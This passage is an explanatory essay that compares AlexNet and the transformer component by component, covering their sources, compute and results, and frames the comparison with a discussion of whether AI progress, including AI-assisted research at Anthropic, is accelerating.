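# Architectural novelty and the pace of AI progress, from AlexNet to the transformer and after

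## What the two questions are and the background they need

AlexNet and the transformer are designs for artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, which recognizes objects in photographs. In 2017, eight researchers at Google published the transformer as a system for translating text, and it is now the basis of language models such as ChatGPT and Claude. Histories of the field usually treat both as breakthroughs.

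AlexNet and the transformer both beat earlier systems by wide margins. AlexNet won the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and an error was counted when the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best hand-engineered system, according to the textbook chapter *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) reported that the transformer beat every earlier English-to-German translation system by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard score of how closely a translation matches human ones.

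Yet almost every part of both designs had already been published. The same textbook chapter describes AlexNet as a scaled-up LeNet, a far smaller network that grew out of Yann LeCun's work in 1989. Vaswani and colleagues cite earlier papers for attention (an operation that lets each word draw information directly from other words) and for most of the machinery around it. The main novelty they claimed was removing the two operations that earlier translation systems had relied on and building a system on attention alone.

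A second oddity is that the AI company Anthropic appears to have sped up its progress recently, with no publicly known replacement for the transformer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying the company and published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. TheSequence's *The Age of Research Is Overrated. AI Engineering Is Winning* (2026) notes that almost every leading model released in 2026 still has a transformer somewhere inside. A replacement could exist without being public, since the leading companies keep the details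 of their strongest models secret, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

The first question is whether these architectures were new, and if so, in what sense. The second is whether AI progress is accelerating. One could answer the first by reading old papers and the second by measuring models, and neither answer would settle the other. People connect them because they believe that fast progress needs a new architecture every so often. If it does, and nothing has replaced the transformer since 2017, then progress should slow as the transformer's gains run out. METR's estimate points the other way. This could be because progress does not need new architectures, because a new one exists that outsiders have not seen or have classed as a minor change, or because the measures miss the kind of progress that does need new architectures.

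The history also matters to the claim that AI needs "another transformer," because that claim depends on what the transformer was. If the transformer was mostly a recombination of known parts, the next one may be too, and may look unremarkable when it first appears.

### How a neural network works and learns

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the brightness of pixels into a score for each category, or a stretch of text into a probability for each possible next word. The calculation runs in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. AlexNet has eight such layers and about 60 million weights.

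An activation function is a simple nonlinear rule applied to each number between layers. Without one, a deep network could compute nothing more than a single layer can, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. AlexNet's activation function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

The architecture is the fixed plan: which operations the network applies, in what order, with what connections. Training supplies the weights, by a procedure called gradient descent. The weights start out random. The training program runs the network on some examples, computes a single number for how wrong the outputs were (the loss, L), and works out for each weight w how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

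new w = old w − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The optimizer is the rule that turns these slopes into steps, and practical optimizers are more elaborate than this formula. The AlexNet team's program went through 1.2 million photographs 90 times.

Small design choices can decide whether a deep network learns. Many older networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function whose slope never exceeds 1/4. As the training signal travels backward, it is multiplied by that slope at each layer, so eight sigmoids in a row can shrink it by a factor of 4⁸, or about 65,000, and the early layers hardly learn. ReLU avoids this problem because its slope is 1 for positive inputs.

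Three kinds of layer matter for this history. In a convolutional layer, the network slides one small set of weights across the image, so it can detect the same pattern, such as an edge, anywhere. This reduces the number of weights but not the amount of arithmetic. In the textbook chapter's version of AlexNet, the convolutional layers hold 8% of the weights but do 95% of the multiplications, because the network applies each weight at every position.

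Recurrent networks were the usual tool for text. They read one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and carry forward a running summary, the hidden state. The state at step t depends on the state at step t − 1 and on the new token. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM, or long short-term memory, in 1997. It is a recurrent network with an added memory and small learned gates that control what enters the memory, what stays and what leaves, which helps information survive over long stretches of text. But every recurrent network has to finish one step before it starts the next, so a sentence of 50 tokens takes 50 steps in a row, however many processors are available.

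Attention lets the computer process all positions in a sequence at once during training, instead of one after another. For each position, it computes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content.

Developers now train language models in stages. The first stage, pretraining, has traditionally taken most of the effort. In it, the model reads an enormous amount of text and learns to predict each next token. The usual score for this is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. It is the average, over text the model has not seen, of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 in 20 would score about 3.0, and a probability of 1 in 10 would score about 2.3. Lower is better, but no model can reach zero, because text is not fully predictable. *On the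 Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum at 1.9 for the text in its experiments.

Reinforcement learning comes later. The model attempts problems, a checking program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. This stage produces reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *How LLMs Keep on Getting Better* (Skarupke, 2026) notes that much of the difficulty is in finding good training problems, more than in the learning algorithm.

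All of this costs arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. "Compute" is the total. For AlexNet the sum is short enough to do by hand. One image takes about a billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. The backward pass, which finds the slopes, costs about twice as much as the forward one, so the total triples. Multiply by 1.2 million images and 90 passes:

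10⁹ × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million × 90 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs

That took five to six days on two graphics processors. The larger transformer of 2017 took 2.3 × 10¹⁹, about 35 times as much.

### Four sources of progress

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the standard account, in which AI progress comes from algorithmic innovation, data and compute. Algorithmic innovation is too broad a category for a dispute about architecture because it includes both the design of a network and the way people train it. Separating these gives four sources of progress: architecture, training methods, data and compute.

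Architecture is the plan of the network. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer was a change of architecture, and so is adopting mixture of experts, in which the model sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The training recipe covers the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the methods that stop a network from memorizing its examples, and the sequence of training stages. It also includes the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models, which is probably the most consequential change to language models since 2024 and needed no new architecture.

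Data includes both the amount of training material and its quality. Our World in Data gives estimates of 4 billion tokens of training text for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and almost 13 trillion for GPT-4 in 2023, a more than 3,000-fold increase. Quality is harder to measure. Developers try to improve it by filtering out bad text, choosing the mix and having existing models write new training material. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year.

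To compare such different things, researchers convert the other sources into compute. If a new method needs one unit of compute to reach performance that used to take ten, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. Gundlach and colleagues, for example, cite a 44-fold fall between 2012 and 2019 in the compute needed to match AlexNet. In a newsletter essay on software progress, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, multiplies efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute". A developer who triples efficiency and quadruples training compute raises effective compute twelvefold.

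The contributions of data, compute and architecture are hard to separate. Training on more text takes more arithmetic, so growth in data is partly growth in compute. The transformer let researchers use many processors at once, so some of the later growth in compute arguably came from the architecture. And in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened as the budget grew. When a gain requires both the design and the money, there is no formula for dividing the credit between them.

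### Two senses of acceleration

Suppose some quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year.

| Year | Quantity | Increase over the year | Doublings so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 |

On an ordinary axis, this quantity curves upward because each year adds twice as much as the year before. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, the same numbers form a straight line. Two people can therefore disagree about whether the series is speeding up and both be right, because they are using different scales.

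Which scale to use depends on the question. For someone who wants to know how much more a model will do next year, the size of the increase matters. Asking whether the process behind the growth has changed requires the logarithmic scale, because an unchanged process would produce steady doubling. The dispute over AI is mostly about whether the process has changed, and in that dispute acceleration means that the doubling time gets shorter.

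One example is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with 50% success. *METR Time Horizons* reports an older estimate that the horizon doubles every 7 months, which is 3.3-fold growth per year, and a newer estimate, for recent models, that it doubles about every 3.5 months, or roughly 10-fold per year. If the newer estimate is right, the line on the logarithmic chart has become twice as steep.

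Progress is harder to judge from composite scores such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges results on many benchmarks into one number. In a separate study of whether capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI compares the ECI directly with a straight line, but takes the logarithm of time horizons first. A steady number of index points per year therefore counts as steady progress. METR's "twice" is this type of statement, because it comes from an internal Anthropic version of the ECI, according to Cotra (2026) in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. An index point, unlike an hour, has no meaning outside the index, so whether progress appears to accelerate depends partly on how the index's makers built the scale.

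### Three views, and where they part

One view is that progress depends on rare new architectures. On this view, AlexNet and the transformer each started a period of growth, and the present one will fade unless something comparably different follows. Sutskever's periodization leans this way. As TheSequence reports it, an age of research ran from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling followed until 2025, and now research is returning with much bigger computers. Another view is that progress consists of many small changes together with more data and more compute. Skarupke now holds this view, after once thinking that language models would need breakthroughs to get past their odd failures. A third view, which Cotra defends, is that AI has begun to speed up the research that improves AI.

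The last two are compatible, since one concerns what the improvements are and the other concerns who, or what, is finding them. Still, the three lead to different expectations, and they part on four points:

1. What counts as a new architecture. If a new combination of old parts is enough, AlexNet and the transformer qualify, and mixture of experts might as well. If the parts themselves must be new, even the two famous cases are doubtful.
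2. How much of the gain came from architecture. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits the transformer as an important idea, but puts all later improvements to the core learning algorithm at probably less than tenfold in training efficiency since 2018. Both of the first two camps can use that number. It suggests that one architecture mattered far more than the tweaks that followed, and also that models went on improving for years without another.
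3. Whether the measures show acceleration in the logarithmic sense, and whether they measure the right thing. Much of METR's evidence, as Lorica points out, comes from tasks with clear answers.
4. What caused the speed-up of 2026, and whether it can last. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. If that is right, each better model could help to produce the next one sooner, unless good ideas become harder to find, or the compute to test them runs short, faster than the models improve.

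## AlexNet and the transformer compared part by part

The papers that introduced AlexNet and the transformer were detailed enough for other people to rebuild both designs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, described AlexNet layer by layer in 2012. Vaswani and colleagues did the same for the transformer in 2017. Following one photograph through AlexNet and one phrase through the transformer makes it easier to judge which parts were new.

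### A photograph in AlexNet

Suppose the input is a photograph of a leopard. AlexNet accepts images of one fixed size, so the program shrinks the photograph until its shorter side is 256 pixels, crops it to the central square, and takes a 224 × 224 pixel patch from that square. With three color values per pixel, the patch is a list of 150,528 numbers.

The first layer is convolutional and has 96 kernels. A kernel is a small block of weights, here 11 × 11 pixels by 3 colors. The network lays a kernel over one corner of the patch, multiplies each of its 363 weights by the number underneath, and adds up the products. The sum is large where the image resembles the pattern in the kernel. The network repeats this across the patch, shifting the kernel 4 pixels at a time, to produce a map of about 55 × 55 sums that shows where the pattern occurs. Gradient descent set the weights, so nobody chose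 the patterns. In the trained network, many of these kernels detect edges at a particular angle and others detect blobs of color.

ReLU then replaces the negative sums with zero. After that comes local response normalization, which divides each number by a quantity that grows with the activity of neighboring maps at the same position:

b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

Here a and b are the numbers before and after normalization, and S is the sum of the squares of a and of the numbers at the same position in the four nearest maps. If a is 100 and the four neighbors are all zero, b is about 44. If the neighbors are also 100, b is about 23. Normalization therefore reduces a strong response more when the responses in neighboring maps are also strong.

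The last operation in the first layer is max pooling. The network slides a 3 × 3 window over each map in steps of 2 and keeps only the largest number in each window. This shrinks each map to 27 × 27 and makes the result less sensitive to exactly where the leopard's spots are.

Later layers work the same way, except that their kernels take the previous layer's maps as input instead of color channels. The sizes below are before pooling. Layers 1, 2 and 5 have pooling, and layers 1 and 2 also have normalization.

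| Layer | Weights applied | Output | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, convolutional | 96 kernels of 11 × 11 × 3 | 55 × 55 × 96 | 35,000 |
| 2, convolutional | 256 kernels of 5 × 5 × 48 | 27 × 27 × 256 | 307,000 |
| 3, convolutional | 384 kernels of 3 × 3 × 256 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 885,000 |
| 4, convolutional | 384 kernels of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 664,000 |
| 5, convolutional | 256 kernels of 3 × 3 × 192 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 442,000 |
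| 6, dense | every input to every output | 4,096 | 37.7 million |
| 7, dense | every input to every output | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| 8, dense | every input to every output | 1,000 | 4.1 million |

The total is about 61 million parameters, close to the 60 million that Krizhevsky and his co-authors give. The five convolutional layers hold less than 4% of the parameters, but removing any one of the middle layers raised the top-1 error (the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong) by about 2 percentage points.

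The last dense layer produces 1,000 scores, one for each category. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(z₁₀₀₀))

The probabilities that AlexNet assigns to the labels are all positive and add up to 1. For a leopard photograph in the test set, the other likely labels were all kinds of cat.

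The number 48 in the second row of the table comes from a hardware limit. Each graphics processor (GPU) the team used had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole network, so they split the kernels evenly between two GPUs. Each GPU held 48 of the 96 first-layer maps. Kainz explains in *Deep Learning* that layers 2, 4 and 5 take input only from the maps on their own GPU, while layer 3 and the dense layers take input from both. The split had an unplanned side effect in every training run, with the first-layer kernels on one GPU mostly ignoring color and those on the other mostly responding to it.

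With 60 million weights and 1.2 million photographs, the network could easily have memorized its examples. To prevent this, the team mainly used data augmentation and dropout. For data augmentation, the program trained on random 224 × 224 patches and their mirror images, up to 2,048 variants of each photograph, and also varied the color and brightness. For dropout, it set each unit's output in the first two dense layers to zero with a probability of one half at each training step, so that no unit could depend on particular other units being present. At test time, it used all the units and halved their outputs. Krizhevsky and colleagues report that the network overfit substantially if either method was left out, and that dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed.

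The AlexNet paper ranks the architecture's four unusual features by importance, with ReLU first, followed by the two-GPU split, local response normalization and overlapping pooling windows. The benefit of ReLU was speed. In a test on a smaller network and an easier set of images, training reached a 25% error rate six times faster with ReLU than with tanh, an S-shaped function. Normalization lowered the top-5 error (the ImageNet competition's measure) by 1.2 points, and overlapping pooling lowered it by 0.3. The two-GPU network had a top-5 error 1.2 points below that of a one-GPU network, but the one-GPU network had half as many kernels in most convolutional layers, so the comparison really measures the benefit of a bigger network.

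### A phrase in the transformer

The English phrase "the old house" is "das alte Haus" in German. German has several words for "the," and the choice depends on the noun, so a program cannot translate the first word correctly without information about the third.

The program first splits the text into tokens from a shared English and German vocabulary of about 37,000. The network stores an embedding, a list of 512 learned numbers, for each token. If each word is one token, the phrase becomes three lists of 512 numbers.

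Attention by itself takes no account of order, so "old house" and "house old" would be the same to it. To fix this, the program adds a positional encoding to each embedding. This is another list of 512 numbers, made from sine and cosine waves of different lengths:

PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/512))
PE(pos, 2i + 1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/512))

The shortest wave repeats about every 6 positions and the longest about every 63,000, so each position gets a distinct list of numbers. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that the waves would make relative positions easy to learn and might work on sentences longer than those in training. When they replaced the waves with learned numbers, the results were nearly identical.

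The network then multiplies each token's list by three learned matrices, which gives three new lists: a query, a key and a value. To update "the," it compares the query of "the" with the key of every token, including "the" itself. The better the match, the larger the share of that token's value in the average that "the" receives. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, one formula covers the whole phrase:

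Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key. For example, with d = 2, suppose one token's query is (1, 0) and the keys of two tokens are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

1. Multiply the query by each key, number by number, and add up. The first key gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.
2. Divide by √2, or about 1.41. The scores become 0.71 and 0.
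3. Apply softmax. Since e^0.71 is about 2.03 and e^0 is 1, the weights are 2.03/3.03 ≈ 0.67 and 1/3.03 ≈ 0.33.
4. Average the values with these weights. If the values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the output is (6.7, 3.3).

Dividing the attention scores by √d, where d is the length of each query and key vector, keeps softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one token. If the numbers in the queries and keys are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of √d. In the 2017 model d is 64, so scores typically differ by about 8. Softmax would turn a gap of 8 between two tokens into weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003. Small changes in the scores would then hardly change the output, so the gradients would be close to zero. After the division the gap is 1 and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani and his co-authors suspect this is why unscaled dot products worked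 badly, but they report no experiment that tests it directly.

Each layer runs this calculation eight times in parallel, with different learned matrices, and combines the results. The eight copies are called heads. Separate heads can pick out different things that a single weighted average would blur together. In the trained model, some heads linked the verb "making" to the distant words "more difficult," and others linked "its" to the noun it stood for. Using one head with the same total amount of arithmetic lowered the score on the development set by 0.9 BLEU, and using 32 heads lowered it by 0.4.

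A feed-forward network follows attention and processes each token separately. It expands each token's list of 512 numbers to 2,048, applies ReLU and reduces the list to 512 again. These layers hold about 2.1 million weights in an encoder layer, two thirds of the total, compared with 1 million for attention. The survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the lack of recurrence and convolution as the transformer's most impressive feature. The transformer has neither in the usual sense of the words, although Vaswani and his co-authors point out that its feed-forward layers are equivalent to convolutions one token wide.

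Both attention and the feed-forward network have a residual connection, which adds the input back to the output. Layer normalization follows:

output = LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x))

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (2, 4, 6) becomes about (−1.2, 0, 1.2). Learned weights then rescale and shift the result. The normalization keeps the numbers in a moderate range no matter how many layers they pass through.

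Six such layers form the encoder, which turns the English phrase into three lists of numbers that carry context. Six more form the decoder, which produces the German. Each decoder layer has an extra attention step, in which the queries come from the German side and the keys and values come from the encoder's output. This step lets information about "house" affect the choice between "das" and the other articles. After the last decoder layer, a softmax over the vocabulary gives a probability for each possible next token. The program picks "das," feeds it back in, picks "alte," and continues until it produces an end marker.

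### Why attention suits parallel training

When the model translates, it produces one token after another. In training, the correct German phrase is already available, so the program can feed all of it to the decoder and compute every prediction at the same time, while a recurrent network would still have to process the tokens one at a time. To prevent the model from copying the answer, the program sets the attention scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

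Vaswani and colleagues compare the types of layer on three measures, where n is the number of tokens, d is the length of each token's list and k is the width of a convolution kernel:

| Type of layer | Arithmetic per layer | Steps that must run one after another | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | n²d | constant | constant |
| Recurrent | nd² | n | n |
| Convolutional | knd² | constant | logₖ(n) |

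Self-attention is attention among the tokens of one sequence. The path length is the number of operations information passes through between two tokens. In a recurrent network, information from the first word of a 50-word sentence goes through 49 updates to reach the last, and each update may lose or distort some of it. With self-attention, it takes one step. Convolutional layers can also run in parallel, but each covers only k neighboring tokens, so it takes several layers to combine information from distant words. The path length grows with the logarithm of the sequence length if the kernels have widening gaps, and the path is longer with ordinary kernels.

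For a sentence of 50 tokens and d = 512, n²d is about 1.3 million and nd² about 13 million, so self-attention appears to need a tenth of the computation. That comparison somewhat favors self-attention because it leaves out the multiplications that produce the queries, keys and values, which themselves take on the order of nd² operations. The stronger advantage is in the column for sequential steps. A GPU can do thousands of calculations at once but is mostly idle when each one depends on the one before. Self-attention turns the work for a whole sentence into a few large matrix multiplications, which GPUs run efficiently.

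The computation in self-attention grows with the square of the text's length. At 10,000 tokens, n²d is about 20 times nd², where n is the number of tokens and d is the size of each token's vector. The sentences used in 2017 were far too short for this to matter, but for long texts "Attention Is All You Need" suggested restricting each token's attention to nearby tokens.

### Where the parts came from

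Convolution was more than 40 years old when AlexNet used it. Kunihiko Fukushima published a layered network with hand-designed kernels in 1969, and a decade later his neocognitron learned its kernels without labeled examples. From 1989, Yann LeCun's group trained convolutional networks by gradient descent to read handwritten digits. The version of their LeNet in *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* has 61,706 weights, about a thousandth as many as AlexNet. Researchers had also trained such networks on GPUs before AlexNet. Krizhevsky and his co-authors cite a 2011 network by Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to train on four processors. AlexNet used about 25 times as much compute.

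*Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) brought attention into translation. In the systems it built on, one recurrent network (the encoder) compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and a second (the decoder) wrote the translation from that list. These systems translated long sentences badly. The new model kept the encoder's hidden state for every source word, and its decoder took a softmax-weighted average of those states before writing each output word. With training sentences of up to 50 words, this raised the English-to-French score from 17.8 to 26.8 BLEU, and quality no longer dropped on long sentences. The paper's example of why a weighted average helps is "the man," where the French word for "the" depends on the noun, so the system needs to draw on both English words at once.

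The transformer's formula has the same form, but it compares queries and keys by multiplying them, which is much faster on a GPU than the small neural network Bahdanau and colleagues used to score each match. Their system also kept recurrent networks on both sides, linked by attention. Other researchers had applied attention within a single text by 2016, and one model from that year, by Ankur Parikh and three colleagues, used attention without recurrence. One of the four, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, according to the transformer paper's note on contributions.

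Residual connections came to the transformer from image recognition. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, had found that adding layers to a plain convolutional network eventually made it worse. On ImageNet, a network with 34 layers had a top-1 error of 28.5% and one with 18 layers 27.9%. The deeper network did worse on its own training images too, so memorization was not the cause. This was odd, because the deeper network could in principle match the shallower one if its extra layers passed their input through unchanged. Apparently gradient descent had trouble finding that solution. Their remedy was to have each block of layers compute a change, F(x), and add it to the input:

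y = F(x) + x

A shortcut connection adds a block's input to the output of its layers, so the layers only have to output zero to leave the input unchanged. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, while the 18-layer network's stayed at 27.9%. Kaiming He and colleagues cite older uses of shortcut connections and a concurrent design, highway networks, in which learned gates control the shortcut.

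Layer normalization was a year old when the transformer appeared. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, adapted it from batch normalization, which computes averages over a batch, the set of examples that the program processes together. They wanted a version that would work in recurrent networks, so they took the averages over the numbers in one layer for one example. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) adds that this suits texts of varying length, for which averages across a batch may be unreliable.

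The table lists the main parts of both designs. "Reused" means the part was published before the AlexNet or transformer paper. Some of the dates are debatable because people disagree about who first had several of these ideas.

| Component | What it does | Earliest known source | In AlexNet | In the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Detects one pattern at every position | Fukushima, 1969; LeCun, 1989, with gradient descent | Reused | Only in the one-token-wide sense |
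| ReLU | Replaces negative numbers with zero | Fukushima, 1969 | Reused | Reused |
| Max pooling | Keeps the largest number in each window | Early 1990s | Reused, with overlapping windows | No |
| Local response normalization | Dampens a response when neighboring maps are active | Related form by Jarrett and colleagues, 2009 | Introduced in this form | No |
| Split of the network over two GPUs | Fits a larger network into memory | Related form by Cireşan and colleagues, 2011 | Introduced in this form | No |
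| Data augmentation | Makes variants of training examples | 2003 or earlier | Reused | No |
| Dropout | Switches off random units in training | Hinton and colleagues, 2012 | Reused | Reused |
| Softmax | Turns scores into shares that add up to 1 | About 1990 in neural networks | Reused | Reused |
| Dense layers | Connect every input to every output | 1980s or earlier | Reused | Reused, within each token |
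| Token embeddings | Represent each token as a list of numbers | 2003 or earlier | No | Reused |
| Encoder and decoder | Read one sequence and write another | 2014, with precursors from 1997 | No | Reused |
| Attention | Takes a content-weighted average over positions | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 | No | Reused |
| Self-attention | Applies attention within one sequence | 2016 | No | Reused |
| Division by √d | Keeps attention scores moderate | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | No | Introduced |
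| Multiple heads | Run several attention calculations in parallel | Vaswani and colleagues, 2017 | No | Introduced |
| Positional encoding | Adds information about word order | Learned versions before mid-2017 | No | Introduced in its wave form |
| Residual connections | Add a block's input to its output | He and colleagues, 2015, with older relatives | No | Reused |
| Layer normalization | Rescales the numbers for each token | Ba and colleagues, 2016 | No | Reused |

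Some of the transformer's parts came from the people who built AlexNet. AlexNet itself used dropout, and all three members of its team had co-written the dropout paper with two others. That paper came out a few months before AlexNet. Sutskever also co-wrote one of the 2014 encoder-decoder papers, and Hinton co-wrote the layer normalization paper.

Each team's new parts seem to explain only some of its success. AlexNet's were the two-GPU split, local response normalization and overlapping pooling. Their measured effects on top-5 error total 2.7 points, if they can be added, while a single AlexNet beat the runner-up by 8 points. ReLU, which the team ranked as most important, was reused from earlier work. In the transformer, using multiple heads added 0.9 BLEU and the sinusoidal form of positional encoding about 0.1. The transformer's main novelty was omitting recurrence, but Vaswani and his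 co-authors did not test that change separately by putting recurrence back into an otherwise unchanged model. Gundlach and colleagues came closer to that comparison eight years later.

### What the two designs share

Gradient descent trains every weight in both networks. Both use ReLU between layers, although the transformer has it only in the feed-forward networks. Both use dropout, at a rate of one half in AlexNet's dense layers and one tenth throughout the smaller of the two transformers in the 2017 paper. Removing dropout from that transformer lowered its BLEU score by 1.2 points, more than reducing attention to one head did. Both networks apply softmax at the output, and the transformer also applies it inside every attention head.

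AlexNet and the transformer are both stacks of similar layers, but the transformer's layers are more uniform. AlexNet's layers differ in kernel size and number of maps, so its designers had to choose these for each layer. The transformer's six encoder layers all follow one plan with the same dimensions, so enlarging it mostly means changing a few numbers. The smaller of the two original transformers has 65 million weights, only slightly more than AlexNet, and the larger has 213 million.

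AlexNet and the transformer also both suit GPUs. Convolution consists of a huge number of small calculations that do not depend on one another, and so does attention during training. The AlexNet team wrote and released their own GPU code for convolution. They thought their results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

AlexNet and the transformer differ most in how they move information between positions. AlexNet combines neighboring pixels using weights that are fixed by training and are the same for every photograph. The transformer learns matrices that produce queries and keys, which it uses to compute new weights between words for each sentence. This lets "the" draw mainly on "house" in one sentence and on a word 30 places away in the next.

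AlexNet also builds in more assumptions about its data than the transformer does. Krizhevsky and his co-authors describe convolution as prior knowledge about images: nearby pixels belong together, and a pattern has the same meaning wherever it occurs. Attention assumes much less about which positions matter to one another, and even word order has to be added separately. This may be part of why the transformer was later applied so easily to other kinds of data. The 2017 paper included an early sign of this, a four-layer transformer that learned to mark the grammatical structure of English sentences with little task-specific adjustment. Trained on only 40,000 sentences, it scored 91.3, just below the 91.7 of the best comparable earlier system.

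### Results and training compute

AlexNet's 15.3% error rate in the 2012 competition came from averaging the predictions of seven networks. The team had first trained two of them on a larger ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Using only the competition's images, one network had an error rate of 18.2%, and five averaged together had 16.4%. The runner-up, at 26.2%, also averaged several classifiers, so it is fairer to compare it with the five networks, which gives a gap of 9.8 points instead of the official 10.9. AlexNet's lead was also very large on the 2010 version of the competition, where one network had an error rate of 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published system.

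The larger transformer scored 28.4 BLEU on English to German, compared with 26.0 for the best earlier single model and 26.4 for the best earlier ensemble, a convolutional system. Its lead on English to French was smaller, at 41.8 compared with 41.3 for the best earlier ensemble. The paper's text gives 41.0 in one place, which would put the transformer slightly behind. The smaller transformer beat all the earlier systems on German with 27.3, but scored below them on French with 38.1.

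The claim that the transformer took less compute to train also depends on the comparison. On German, the smaller transformer used the least compute of any model with a listed figure, at 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The larger one used 2.3 × 10¹⁹, well below the ensembles' 7.7 × 10¹⁹ to 1.8 × 10²⁰, but as much as Google's earlier recurrent system and more than twice as much as the single convolutional model. On French, the larger transformer used several times less compute than every earlier system with a listed figure.

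The factor of 35 between AlexNet's training compute and the larger transformer's is probably too high, because the two figures behind it rest on different methods. The AlexNet figure comes from counting operations. Vaswani and his co-authors multiplied training time by hardware speed: 3.5 days on 8 GPUs at 9.5 trillion operations per second each. This assumes that the GPUs ran close to their maximum speed throughout, which they rarely do. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts operations for the transformer as well:

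3.1 × 10⁸ per token × 3 × 25,000 tokens × 300,000 steps ≈ 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs

Estimates of training compute multiply the operations in the forward pass by 3 to account for the backward pass. OpenAI estimates 7.7 × 10¹⁸ operations for the transformer and about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for AlexNet, a factor of 16. The transformer took 28 GPU-days and AlexNet about 11, and the transformer's GPUs were about six times as fast, which gives a similar factor of 15. The true ratio is therefore probably between 10 and 20.

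Relative to other projects of its time, the transformer used less compute than AlexNet did. OpenAI lists AlexNet among results that used a lot of compute for their day, and the transformer among important results that needed only modest amounts. In November 2016, seven months before the transformer paper, Google researchers published an automated search for better architectures that trained 12,800 small image networks. By OpenAI's estimates, that search used about 250 times as much compute as the transformer.

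## What has changed in each line of networks since the first paper

Within three years of AlexNet's win, image networks had lost most of the parts that made AlexNet unusual, and a successful design from 2020 used almost no convolution. By contrast, language models in 2026 still stack the transformer's attention and feed-forward layers, but nearly everything inside those layers has changed since 2017, and some models have replaced most of the attention too.

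### From AlexNet to the vision transformer

AlexNet has eight layers with weights, and its early successors mainly added more. In 2014, Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford built VGG, which has up to 19 and uses only 3 × 3 kernels. Two 3 × 3 layers in a row cover the same area as a single 5 × 5 layer, but they need 18 weights instead of 25 for each pair of input and output maps, and they allow a ReLU in between.

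A Google team built GoogLeNet in the same year. Each of its modules runs 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 convolutions and a pooling step on the same input and stacks the resulting maps, so the designers did not have to choose one kernel size per layer. To limit the computation, extra 1 × 1 convolutions first reduce the number of maps. In the first module, this cuts the weights of the 5 × 5 branch from 153,600 to about 15,900.

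ResNet followed in 2015. Its residual connections, also called skip connections, let Kaiming He and his colleagues train a network of 152 layers. By then the design no longer included local response normalization, dropout, the split over two GPUs, or two of AlexNet's three dense layers.

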